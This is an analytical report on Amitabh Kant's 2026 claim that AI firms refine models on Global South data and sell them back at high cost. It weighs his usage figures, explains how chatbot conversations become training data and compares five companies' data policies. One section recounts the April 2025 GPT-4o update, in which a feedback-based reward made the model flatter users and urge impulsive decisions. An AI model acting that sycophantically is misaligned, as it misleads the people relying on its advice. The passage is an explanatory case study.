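# Amitabh Kant's claim that US AI models are trained on Global South data and sold back at high cost

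## What Kant said and what it refers to

On 17 February 2026 Amitabh Kant, a retired Indian civil servant, told an audience in New Delhi that AI companies are improving their models with data from the Global South and will later sell products back to the same countries at a very high price. The Global South here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, taken as a political group. Kant wanted India and its peers to have their own models, improved on their own data. The models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on them.

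Kant spoke on the second day of the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and the first held in the Global South. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000, with twenty-two heads of state or government. The Bletchley meeting dealt with the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models, while the Indian summit focused on who gets to use AI, in which languages, and who controls the computing power behind it. Ninety-two countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a closing declaration that does not contain the word "safety".

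The summit was also a place to do business, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called it "more of a tradeshow". The Secretariat's *AI Must Be Multilingual For An Equal Society* listed the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the guests, and Singh and colleagues counted over $200 billion in investment announcements. So Kant was criticising an industry that India was courting that same week. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, signed two voluntary commitments there, to publish aggregate findings on how people use their systems and to test their models better in underrepresented languages. Neither commitment covers prices or payment for data.

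Kant joined the Indian Administrative Service in 1980 and ran NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, from 2016 to 2022. In July 2022, according to Rediff's *Amitabh Kant resigns as G20 sherpa* (2025), he became India's sherpa for the G20, the official who negotiates for the prime minister before the yearly summit of large economies. He resigned on 16 June 2025, as Saha (2025) reported in *G20 Sherpa Amitabh Kant steps down after 45 years of public service*. Eight months later, Free Press Journal's *India Gives 33% More Data To ChatGPT Than US* (2026) and The Statesman's *Amitabh Kant urges Global South including India to build indigenous AI models* (2026) still called him the G20 sherpa in their same-day reports of his remarks. He spoke in New Delhi as a well-connected former official, and his remarks were not a statement of Indian policy.

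The session was a 55-minute morning panel. The press gave its title as "AI for India's Next Billion", but the title on the organiser's page, CEEW's *AI for the Next Billion* (2026), mentions the Global South instead of India. (CEEW is the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian think tank.) Free Press Journal named the other speakers as Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations, Arunabha Ghosh of CEEW, Claire Melamed and Kunalika Gautam of the UN Foundation, Ruchira Goyal of Sustainable Food Systems, and Safiya Husain of Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people to produce training data. Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026) also quoted Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology. Thigo said that a ChatGPT subscription at around $20 a month is already too expensive for many Kenyans, and asked for prices that vary with what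 a country can afford. Kant, by contrast, wanted an alternative to the foreign product.

### The wording and the three claims

Business Today (2026) printed the fullest version of Kant's words. Kant said that India gives ChatGPT 33 per cent more data than the United States does, that the models are "getting refined" with data from the Global South, and that the companies will "sell you products at a very high cost tomorrow". He said it was therefore important that the models India or the Global South builds "are made better on their own data". The Secretariat transcribed the same sentences without "very" or "tomorrow". Kant does not say "American" in either version, and the only company he names is OpenAI. Business Today added "American" in its own summary, which is fair enough given what Kant had written about American policy a few months before.

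Kant's statement makes three claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. The claim that the models improve on data from the Global South is about engineering, and evidence of what companies collect and how they train their models can settle it. The claim about very high cost is a forecast about a market, so it matters whether Kant said "tomorrow". The free plans of early 2026 neither refute nor support that forecast. Prices will depend mostly on how much competition the sellers face once people rely on the product.

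The remaining claim, that India and the Global South should have models built on their own data, is advice, and it does not follow from the other two without further argument. A country that supplies valuable data and expects to be overcharged could instead tax the seller, regulate the price, charge for the data or run a model that someone else gives away. It might also have good reasons to build its own model even if OpenAI had no Indian data, and Kant has offered some of those reasons elsewhere. Taken literally, his sentence is narrower than the headlines, since he said that *when* India builds models, Indian data should improve them. Sharma (2026), in *Global South should make own AI models using local data*, took this as a call to start building, as most reporters did. Kant's earlier statements support that reading, though Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win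 the AI Race* later reported his argument that India need not build the world's biggest models.

### "Refined" and "trained"

Several reports changed Kant's verb from "refine" to "train". Zee Business' *India AI Summit 2026* (2026) said that language models "are trained on vast amounts of data from India and other developing countries". Republic's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quoted Kant on data "helping refine models", but its paraphrase just above the quotation mentioned data that companies use to train them. Sharma also wrote "train". The two words refer to different stages of making a model, and a different kind of data matters at each.

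A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Developers who build products on a commercial model also pay by the token. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model processes trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, books and computer code. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Given "The monsoon reaches Kerala in", it might give "June" a probability of 50 per cent. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely next time. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 0.11 for 90 per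 cent. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning as training reduces this error over trillions of tokens.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with a list of similar questions. Post-training fixes this with far less data, chosen much more carefully. This data consists of example answers written by people or other models, ratings of which of two answers is better, and tasks such as mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result. Usage data, meaning what people type, upload and rate while using a product, is well suited to this stage because it shows what users ask for and where the model's answers fall short.

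If "trained" is the right word and it refers to pretraining, then people in the Global South supplied some of the text the model learned from, and it would know less without that text. "Refined" is a more modest claim, because it means other people's text had already made the model capable. India's contribution is then worth however much the refinement improved the model, which could be a lot for Hindi or Tamil and almost nothing for writing software.

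In one respect, though, the word "refined" makes Kant's case stronger. Much of the text for pretraining comes from public web pages, which an Indian laboratory can collect as easily as a Californian one, but only the company that ran a chatbot has its conversation logs. If refinement depends on usage data, a company with hundreds of millions of users has data that a newcomer in Bengaluru cannot get.

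Kant is partly responsible for the mix-up, along with the journalists. He had written in October 2025 that companies use "our data to train more superior, closed-source AI models". He seems to use "train" and "refine" interchangeably, so his saying "refined" that morning is weak evidence of which he meant. Testing the claim still requires distinguishing between the two.

A "closed-source" model runs only on computers that its maker controls or approves, and customers send it text and get an answer back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and train it further. The developer usually keeps the training data private, so an open-weight model is less open than open-source software. Indian companies already use open-weight models commercially. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*,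 by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, describes the debate in November 2026 after Sarvam, an AI company with government-supported access to processors, announced a service for running open-weight models, several of them Chinese. A company selling a closed model will struggle to charge far more than it costs a rival to run an open-weight model of similar quality, so Kant's price forecast depends on how much better the closed models are.

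### AI as public infrastructure

The line about data was a small part of what Kant said on the panel. He spent most of his time on whether AI would reach people below the poverty line, which he said would require it to work in many languages. Otherwise, Sharma quoted him as saying, it "will cut out a large section of the population". This requirement is in tension with his complaint, because a foreign model gets better at Marathi partly by training on what people write in Marathi. The flow of data that Kant objects to therefore helps make AI products work in the languages of poorer Indians. His position is consistent only if Indian models can do that job as well, or if the foreign companies give something back for the data.

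His template was digital public infrastructure, meaning shared public systems on which private firms build their own services. The best-known Indian ones are Aadhaar, for proving identity, and UPI, for instant payments between banks. Instead of building its own identity check, a new lender or payments app can connect to the public system through an open API, a published interface that lets one program use another. Kant credited this arrangement with letting India "leapfrog 50 years of progress in seven years", and listed payments, stock trading, insurance and small loans as the services that came out of it.

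How this applies to AI is less clear. Business Today and Free Press Journal both report that Kant called for "digital public identity in AI", with private firms competing on top of it, but neither explains the phrase. He was clearer in a post on X quoted by The Statesman: "Build open, interoperable rails, allow competition, and let scale dramatically reduce costs." In the same post, he wrote that AI is "not fit for purpose" if it does not work for low-income users, people on slow connections, people who do not speak English, farmers or small businesses. A foreign model could in principle meet these standards of access.

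The comparison is weakest on cost. An extra transfer on an existing payments network costs almost nothing, but every answer from a language model uses processor time and electricity that somebody has to pay for. A public layer for AI could consist of shared datasets, subsidised computing or a free model, and these would need very different budgets. Kant did not say in the reported remarks which he meant.

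### Earlier versions of the argument

Kant came to this argument gradually. In October 2024, while still sherpa, he said AI should be used to "improve human development in place of creating LLMs", according to NDTV's *AI Is Inevitable, Will Bring In New Kinds Of Jobs*.

By the first half of 2025, Kant wanted India to have its own models. "We cannot be colonies of the USA and China," he said in a speech covered by Outlook Business' *India Can't be US, China's Colony*. He was speaking at the launch of the 2025 *State of India's Digital Economy* report, from the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER) and the investment company Prosus. According to the report, those two countries received 80 per cent of venture capital investment in AI across the 32 countries it compared. Outlook Business reported that Kant wanted to preserve India's history and culture. He was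 also encouraged by DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that had built strong models despite American restrictions. The article does not mention foreigners taking Indian data and selling it back.

It does in Kant (2025), in *Made in India AI, for India and the world*, an article for the Hindustan Times of 1 October 2025. If India did not become self-reliant, he wrote, it might end up with "AI services powered by our own data, but owned by others", which those owners would then sell back to it. He gave three reasons for building at home:

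- domestic models would draw private investment and help Indian startups;
- models fitted to India's languages and culture would be of use to every Indian;
- national security calls for models with clear records of where their data came from, so that nobody can hide malicious behaviour in them.

None of the three depends on who profits from Indian data.

The article also describes an economic mechanism that the panel remark leaves out. Kant wrote that OpenAI was losing $1–2 billion a month by giving its service away to attract users, and he called this "predatory pricing". Economists use that term for selling at a loss to drive out competitors and then raising the price once they have gone. The losses alone do not establish predatory pricing, since young technology companies often lose money while they grow. The strategy is profitable only if customers have no alternative when the price rises.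 Kant did not argue in the article's opening passages that this would be the case, and his proposal there was milder than his criticism. He wrote that India should let global models operate in the country under rules that encourage both Indian and foreign investment.

His harshest version came a few weeks later and is the least well documented. Ajay's Startup Pedia article *This is neo colonization in very stealth mode* quotes Kant at "a public event" without giving the place or date. He had said it by November 2025, when a Signpost News column repeated part of the quotation. He was talking about one Indian telephone operator's partnership with the AI search company Perplexity, another's with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's work with Indian universities. In each case, he said, Indian data flowed out, and the companies were "using data at zero cost and exporting at billions and billions" and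 would sell their products back to India "at very high prices".

The claim draws on the history of colonial trade, in which raw cotton left India and came back as expensive cloth. Unlike cotton, data remains in India after a company copies it. An Indian developer can use a Bengali webpage just as easily after OpenAI has read it. The comparison fits conversation logs better, since the company holds the only full set. Even there, the user received an answer as a kind of compensation, though nobody negotiated it.

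On 3 December 2025, the news agency IANS's *Amitabh Kant warns India risks falling behind without sovereign AI infrastructure* reported a speech Kant gave at an awards event run by the newspaper Mint. He repeated, almost word for word, the sentence from his article about services that others own and sell back, and asked for foreign models to run on computers inside India. He also said India was reportedly ChatGPT's largest market by monthly users, about 33 per cent ahead of the United States. Eleven weeks later, in New Delhi, he used the 33 per cent figure as a measure of data instead.

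## The claim that India supplies 33 per cent more data than the United States

Kant gave one number in his remarks about data, saying that India gives ChatGPT "33 per cent more data than the US is doing", as worded in Business Today's *Models are getting refined on our data* (2026). The press reports of the panel give no source for the figure. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), released the same month, breaks Indian messages down by age and topic but gives no total.

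Kant had already used the 33 per cent figure in a speech on 3 December 2025, covered by IANS, for India's reported lead over the United States in monthly ChatGPT users. The data claim involves the same product, countries and percentage, so it is probably the user figure restated as a data figure. This is an inference, since Kant did not explain the number in either speech as reported.

Some reporters then changed the claim again, from a third more data than the United States to a third of the world's total, which is a much larger quantity. Outlook Business wrote that India alone contributes "nearly 33 percent of the data" that companies use to refine their models, and Zee Business' *Amitabh Kant highlights India's expanding role in global AI data contribution* (2026) made the same change. According to OpenAI figures relayed by the software vendor Superlines in its *Essential ChatGPT Statistics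 for 2026*, people send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and over 330 million of them, or about 13 per cent, come from the United States. A third more would be 440 million messages, or 18 per cent of the total, roughly half of the share Outlook Business printed.

### Looking for the origin of the user figure

The best-known count of ChatGPT's monthly active users (people who used it at least once in a month) by country before Kant's December speech came from Mary Meeker, an American investor who publishes surveys of the technology industry. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, her 2025 report on AI put India's share of the world total at 13.5 per cent, the United States' at 8.9 per cent and Indonesia's at 5.7 per cent. The shares are for April 2025, according to Ganguly's *India becomes the largest user of ChatGPT globally, surpassing the US*.

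In Meeker's report, India's share of 13.5 per cent was 52 per cent larger than the American share of 8.9 per cent. The American share was 34 per cent smaller than India's, which is close to Kant's 33 per cent. Someone may have calculated the gap that way and then quoted it as India's lead, but this is a guess. Kant may equally have seen an unpublished count.

Two more counts appeared on 17 December, two weeks after the speech and so probably too late to be his source. Bank of America Securities put ChatGPT's monthly users in India at 145 million. Business Standard's *India tops global active users for AI apps; telcos to monetise* (2025) reported that the bank ranked India first in the world for both daily and monthly users of AI apps. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, put ChatGPT's daily users in India at 73 million, more than double the American number and about seven times the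 Indian number a year earlier, according to a Reuters story published in Khaleej Times as *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025). Sensor Tower also found that 46 per cent of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened the app daily in November. Dividing 73 million by 0.46 gives about 159 million monthly users, in the same range as the bank's figure.

In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the Times of India that India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users on free and paid plans. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026) noted that this placed India behind the United States. According to EconoTimes' *ET Says India Has Most ChatGPT Weekly Active Users* (2026), Altman gave that ranking on 14 February, three days before Kant said that India supplied a third more data than the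 United States.

India has since overtaken the United States. In November 2026 Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI in India, told The Economic Times that India now ranks first by weekly users and that its user base had doubled since January. Altman has also put India ahead, according to the Malayalam-language Madhyamam's *India Beats US in ChatGPT Users* (2026). Singh gave no headcount, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) pointed out that the doubling doesn't give one without the January figure. If that figure was close to February's 100 million, India would now have around 200 million weekly users. The size of its lead over the United States remains unknown.

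### Why app panels and company counts differ

OpenAI can count everybody who sent a message during the week. Sensor Tower has no access to OpenAI's logs, so it has to estimate each country's usage from the behaviour of a panel of people. The panel has 5 million people worldwide, according to Muppidi in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*. If it represents a country badly, the national figure will be wrong. App estimates also leave out people who open ChatGPT in a web browser.

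The Indian figures are quite consistent despite this. There were 73 million daily users, 100 million weekly users and 145 to 159 million monthly users, rising with the length of the period as expected. Altman's 100 million was also about 12.5 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users worldwide, close to Meeker's 13.5 per cent.

The American figures do not fit. If India's 73 million was more than double the American number, fewer than 37 million Americans opened the app on a typical day in December. Altman's ranking means that more than 100 million Americans used ChatGPT in a week two months later. Part of this gap comes from people who do not use ChatGPT every day, and much of the rest probably comes from people who use it in a browser, since many Americans work at a computer all day. *AI Usage by Country* (2025), an online directory's estimate of web visits to more than 10,500 AI tools,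 gave the United States 21.8 per cent of visits in December 2025 and India 10.2 per cent. A directory's estimate is weak evidence, and it covers far more than ChatGPT, but the American lead is consistent with Americans using browsers more.

*The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a similar mismatch at the global level. Between November 2024 and November 2025, ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times while its weekly users roughly tripled, probably because people were moving to the app. The article also states that India has over twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. That is true of daily app users, but OpenAI's weekly count two months later contradicts it for users in general.

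### From users to a volume of data

Even a perfect count of users would not give the amount of data. For chatbot conversations, that amount is a product of four numbers:

*data supplied = users × messages per user × tokens per message × share of users whose chats the company may use*

The first two numbers must cover the same period, such as a week. The last depends on people's plans and account settings. Kant's step from 33 per cent more users to 33 per cent more data is valid only if the product of the other three numbers is the same in both countries.

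A difference in messages per user could reverse the result. If India has 1.33 times as many users as the United States, but each American user sends 1.5 times as many messages as each Indian user and nothing else differs, India supplies 1.33 ÷ 1.5 = 0.89 times as much data, or 11 per cent less. The 1.5 is an assumption made for illustration. The table repeats the calculation for each of the counts.

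| Count | What it measures | Indian users per American user | India's data if both send equally | India's data if Americans send 1.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant, December 2025 | Monthly users, no source given | 1.33 | 33% more | 11% less |
| Meeker, April 2025 | Monthly app users | 1.52 | 52% more | 1% more |
| Sensor Tower, December 2025 | Daily app users | More than 2 | More than 100% more | More than 33% more |
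| OpenAI, February 2026 | Weekly users | Less than 1 | Less | More than 33% less |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Weekly users | More than 1 | More | Unknown |

Americans sent about 13 per cent of all messages, according to figures relayed by Superlines, and made up 8.9 per cent of app users in Meeker's report. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the average American user sent about 1.5 times as many messages as the average user worldwide. But if the app figures miss many Americans, as Altman's ranking suggests, the American share of users was above 12.5 per cent and most of the difference disappears.

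If Indians send as many messages as the average user, India's share of messages equals its share of users, which is 13.5 per cent on Meeker's count or 12.5 per cent on OpenAI's, compared with 13 per cent for the United States. For India to have been a third ahead, Indian users would have had to average 1.3 to 1.4 times as many messages as users worldwide. The figures come from different months, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests the two countries were nearly equal at the time of Kant's speech. With India's user base doubling during 2026, India may well send more messages than the United States by now.

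A direct comparison would need message totals by country. The closest source is OpenAI Signals, a set of usage statistics that the company launched in February 2026 and updates regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) includes a map that ranks countries by messages sent per person, based on the whole population, including people who have never used ChatGPT. The map gives each country's rank but not its number of messages. It covers only individual plans, so it excludes businesses and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

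India's place on that map does not show whether Kant's claim is true, because India has more than four times as many people as the United States. Americans send about one message per person per day. Indians would need to send only about 0.3 each to send a third more in total, so Kant could be right even if India ranks low in messages per person. India accounted for 5.8 per cent of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in one week of November 2025, second only to the United States. Anthropic attributed this to India's large population, since the average Indian was not a heavy user.

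### What kind of data it is

Messages also differ in length and in how much a model could learn from them. People aged 18 to 24 send just under half of India's messages, compared with about a third worldwide. OpenAI reports that Indian users ask about coding at nearly three times the global median rate. A question with a page of code pasted into it contains many more tokens than a request for a recipe, so Indian messages may be longer than average.

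Free Press Journal's *India Joins World's Most Advanced AI Markets* (2026) reported another OpenAI figure, which places India among the top five countries for reasoning tokens per subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan. This doesn't support Kant's claim, because the model generates reasoning tokens while working out an answer. They measure how much reasoning the model does for Indian subscribers, not how much text those subscribers supply.

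By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Hindi was not among these, although India was at least the second-largest market. One reason may be that Indians divide their messages among many languages, so no single one ranks high. Another is that many write to ChatGPT in English. OpenAI classifies each user by the language they use in the most messages, so someone who writes mostly in English and sometimes in Tamil counts as an English user.

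This weakens the idea that India contributes mainly Indian-language text, though the mixture may still be valuable. Five analysts told Reuters, in a story carried by Khaleej Times, that free plans in India would give the companies conversations that mix languages and dialects, which existing training data largely lacks. If they are right, a small amount of such text could be worth more to a developer than a large amount of ordinary English, and total volume would be a poor measure of India's contribution.

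The language figures support Kant's broader claim about the Global South better than they support his comparison of India and the United States. Much of the world's Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic comes from Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, though Spain, Portugal and Spanish speakers in the United States also contribute. OpenAI also found that weekly users had grown fastest, relative to their July 2023 numbers, in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a measure of income, health and education. In Meeker's report, India and Indonesia together had more than twice the American share of app users.

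### The 22 per cent figure

Kant gave another figure six months after the summit. "India will provide 22 per cent of the global data," he said at an event on 21 August 2026, according to Business Today's *'India has not lost the AI race,' says Amitabh Kant* (2026). The article gives no source for this figure either and does not specify which data he meant.

Kant may have meant all the digital data that people in India produce, including payments, photographs and video. India has about 18 per cent of the world's population, so 22 per cent would be a little above its share. Most of that data never reaches a language model. But Kant went on to talk about almost $200 billion of planned data centres and said that "data will be processed here", which suggests that the figure may be a forecast of how much computing will take place in India, including work on data from other countries.

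If he meant the data that AI companies train on, the new figure is compatible with his February claim. If India supplies 22 per cent of the data, and that is a third more than the United States supplies, the United States supplies 16.5 per cent. The new figure is not compatible with the version in Outlook Business and Zee Business, in which India was already supplying 33 per cent of the data in February.

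## How chatbot conversations are used to train models

Only a fraction of the messages people in India send to ChatGPT are used to train models. The most detailed public account of how ChatGPT conversations become training data is *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wrote with three provincial regulators. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT in its first months, both since retired. OpenAI refused to let the investigators examine its systems, so much of the account relies on the company's written answers and interviews with its staff.

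OpenAI pretrained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on trillions of words, more than 99 per cent of them from publicly accessible sources and the rest from licensed collections. It used conversations with users only in post-training, alongside dialogues written by paid trainers. Kant's word "refined" therefore fits these models well. It is harder to be sure about current models, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* still lists users as a source of training data but does not specify the stage.

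### From the phone to the training set

Suppose a student in Nagpur uploads a photo of her father's crop-insurance form to ChatGPT on the free plan and asks, in a mix of Marathi and English, which boxes to fill in. The model misreads a heading, and she presses the thumbs-down button.

OpenAI now holds her question, the photograph, the reply and the rating. It says it and its contractors store content "in the US and around the world", but doesn't name the countries. If she deletes the chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days, unless it has already detached the chat from her account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons.

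ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which permits training on users' chats, is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. New users see a notice that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them. When the Canadian investigators tested ChatGPT, they saw this notice only once, at sign-up.

The student can switch the setting off, but this protects only conversations she starts afterwards. She can also use Temporary Chat. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it does not train on these chats. Few people seem to do either. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that by October 2023 only a negligible number of users in Canada had opted out. The regulators doubted that this reflected what people wanted, partly because until April 2024 anyone who opted out also lost their chat history.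 No comparable figure for India is public. If Indians opt out as rarely as Canadians did, nearly all of their conversations on personal plans are available for training.

OpenAI next detaches the chat from the student's account and filters out personal details. The filter it used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 removed only certain identifiers, so a remark about somebody's illness or religion could stay in. The company has since built its own tool, which found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal details in a public benchmark after some training on that benchmark. It also wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent of harmless passages. These overall rates don't show how well the tool recognises a name or address in Marathi typed in Latin letters. OpenAI told the regulators that it kept the filtered conversations for up to three years.

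The least is known about how conversations are selected. OpenAI said it had used a "small subset" of conversations to train the two models, but it has not made public the subset's size or the rule for choosing it. A company could reasonably pick the student's chat because of a thumbs-down, or because of its language if the company wanted to improve its model's Marathi. Choosing at random would mostly produce the kinds of conversations the company already has plenty of, such as requests to rewrite an email in English.

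### Examples, ratings and tests

If OpenAI picks her chat, it can use it in several ways. In the simplest, a person or another model writes the correct answer to her question, and the new model trains on the question and that answer together. Google uses chats with Gemini, its chatbot, in this way. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a sample of chats, judge whether the responses were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. The student's chat would supply the question and the photograph but not the answer, because the one she received was wrong.

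Her thumbs-down can also feed a reward signal, a formula or a separate model that scores answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the procedure, which is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When people compare two answers instead of rating one, developers commonly convert their choices into scores by assuming that

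*probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 per cent. The program adjusts its scores to best match the choices people made, and can then score answers that nobody has rated.

The third use of conversations is to test new versions of a model. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers and usage patterns with those for the old version. The test does not change the model's parameters, but the results help OpenAI decide whether to release the new version to everyone. OpenAI also measures the quality of its models, and plans later evaluation and training,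 using data that business customers choose to share.

### The rules at five companies

The main consumer chatbots have similar policies, though the details matter to an Indian user.

| Company and date | Default on personal plans | Opt-out | Retention | Exempt customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March and December 2026 | On | Setting, for new chats only; Temporary Chat | Deleted chats: up to 30 days. Filtered training copies: up to three years | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and API, unless they opt in |
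| Google, October 2026 | On for adults (as of March 2025) | Turn off "Keep activity"; temporary chats | 18 months, adjustable; three years for reviewed chats; 72 hours with the setting off | Workspace accounts (as of April 2025) |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | User chooses at sign-up; on unless disabled | Setting, changeable at any time | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days if not | Work, Government, Education and API |
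| Meta, November 2025 | On | Objection form in the UK, EU/EEA and Brazil | No fixed period stated | None stated |
| Perplexity, undated | On | Setting, for later data only | No period stated for personal plans | Enterprise |

Anthropic changed its rule most recently. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October 2025. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of users who had opted in.

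Meta offers Indians the least control. It lists people's interactions with its AI among its training data, and Comparitech, a consumer technology site, found that only users in Britain, the European Economic Area and Brazil could file an objection. Indians who talk to Meta AI in WhatsApp can type a command to delete what the AI has kept from a conversation, according to Clark (2023) in *Privacy Matters*. Meta does not train on private messages between friends unless the user or someone else in the chat shares them with the AI.

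Opting out also does not stop every use of a person's chats. If a Gemini user turns "Keep activity" off and then sends feedback on an answer, Google receives up to 24 hours of surrounding chats, which reviewers may read and the company may keep for three years. Even with the setting off, Google can anonymise chats and use the resulting data to improve its services. Perplexity may still use opted-out users' data for "product improvement", which it lists separately from training.

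Paying for a personal plan does not exempt a user's conversations from training. This matters in India, where the mobile operator Airtel offered 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro. The Leaflet's *"Free AI" for data* (2025) described such deals as free AI in exchange for user data. Perplexity turns training on by default for both Pro subscribers and free users, so the description is fair for anyone who leaves that setting on.

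The exemption for organisations probably makes India's share of the data available for training larger than its share of all messages. Companies that buy business plans or build on the API are exempt by default, while a student on a free plan is not. It seems likely that a larger share of American than Indian use runs through employers' accounts, though no published figures show whether it does. If so, a message from India is more likely to be available for training than one from the United States.

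### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback changing a model is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see the problem. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

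The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.4 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people dislike hearing no. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on the ratings.

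| Weight on main signal / thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training pushes the model towards candour in the first case and towards flattery in the second, even though the answers and people's opinions of them are the same in both. With these scores, the switch happens when the weight on the main signal falls below 62.5 per cent.

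Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company went ahead because the automated evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

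This episode supports Kant in one respect, because it shows that ratings from ordinary users can change how a model behaves for everyone, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. It also undermines his use of volume to measure a country's contribution. The ratings were misleading because people tend to reward agreement, and a thousand times as many ratings would have measured that tendency more precisely. The A/B test could not reveal the mistake because it relied on the same kind of approval as the training.

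The case is limited evidence. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal. The case is also poor evidence on whether conversations improve a model's Marathi, because the update changed the model's manner.

### What conversations are good for

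The student's chat is valuable mainly because it records a failure that OpenAI would otherwise have had trouble finding. Someone writing test questions in San Francisco is unlikely to think of a crop-insurance form from Maharashtra, or to ask about it in her mixture of Marathi and English. Google is in a good position to look for such failures because it keeps a record of the language and general location of the chats its reviewers have read.

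Accents support Kant's claim less than they first appear to. To get better at understanding a Bhojpuri speaker's Hindi, a company needs the audio itself, because a transcript doesn't record pronunciation. Google does not use Gemini recordings to improve its services unless the user turns on a separate setting. OpenAI also has a separate control for voice.

Companies can partly replace text from users with synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written or translated. OpenAI says it increasingly trains on synthetic data, and gives multilingual examples as one use, including where real data is sparse. A model can generate any amount of grammatical Marathi, but the result is less likely to reproduce how people in Nagpur write on their phones. A model also can't generate a realistic question about a form without information about what the form looks like.

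Conversations contribute less to mathematics and programming, where much of the recent progress has come from tasks that a computer can check without input from users. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each result with the known answer or runs the code against tests, and the attempts that pass earn the reward. A thumbs-up would be a worse signal, because many people will approve a wrong proof that reads well.

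Conversations are still somewhat useful for these subjects. Anthropic told users that their data would help future models improve at "coding, analysis, and reasoning", and its policy covers sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, on personal plans. These sessions show what programmers are trying to build and where the model gets stuck. A developer can use this to create new checkable tasks, though a model would learn mostly from the tests that check its answers. Since Indian users ask ChatGPT about coding unusually often, they may well be supplying a good deal of the material for such tasks.

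How much models gain from training on users' conversations remains unclear. OpenAI says that users' content improves its models' accuracy, general capabilities and safety, and Anthropic makes similar claims, but neither company quantifies the improvement. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners accepted that some user data may be necessary to train a chatbot properly, but they relied on OpenAI's explanations and had no measurement of how much worse the model would be without that data. On this evidence, the benefit is most plausibly substantial for local tasks and informal Indian-language writing, and small for the skills that make the leading models expensive to build.

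### What India's share would take to measure

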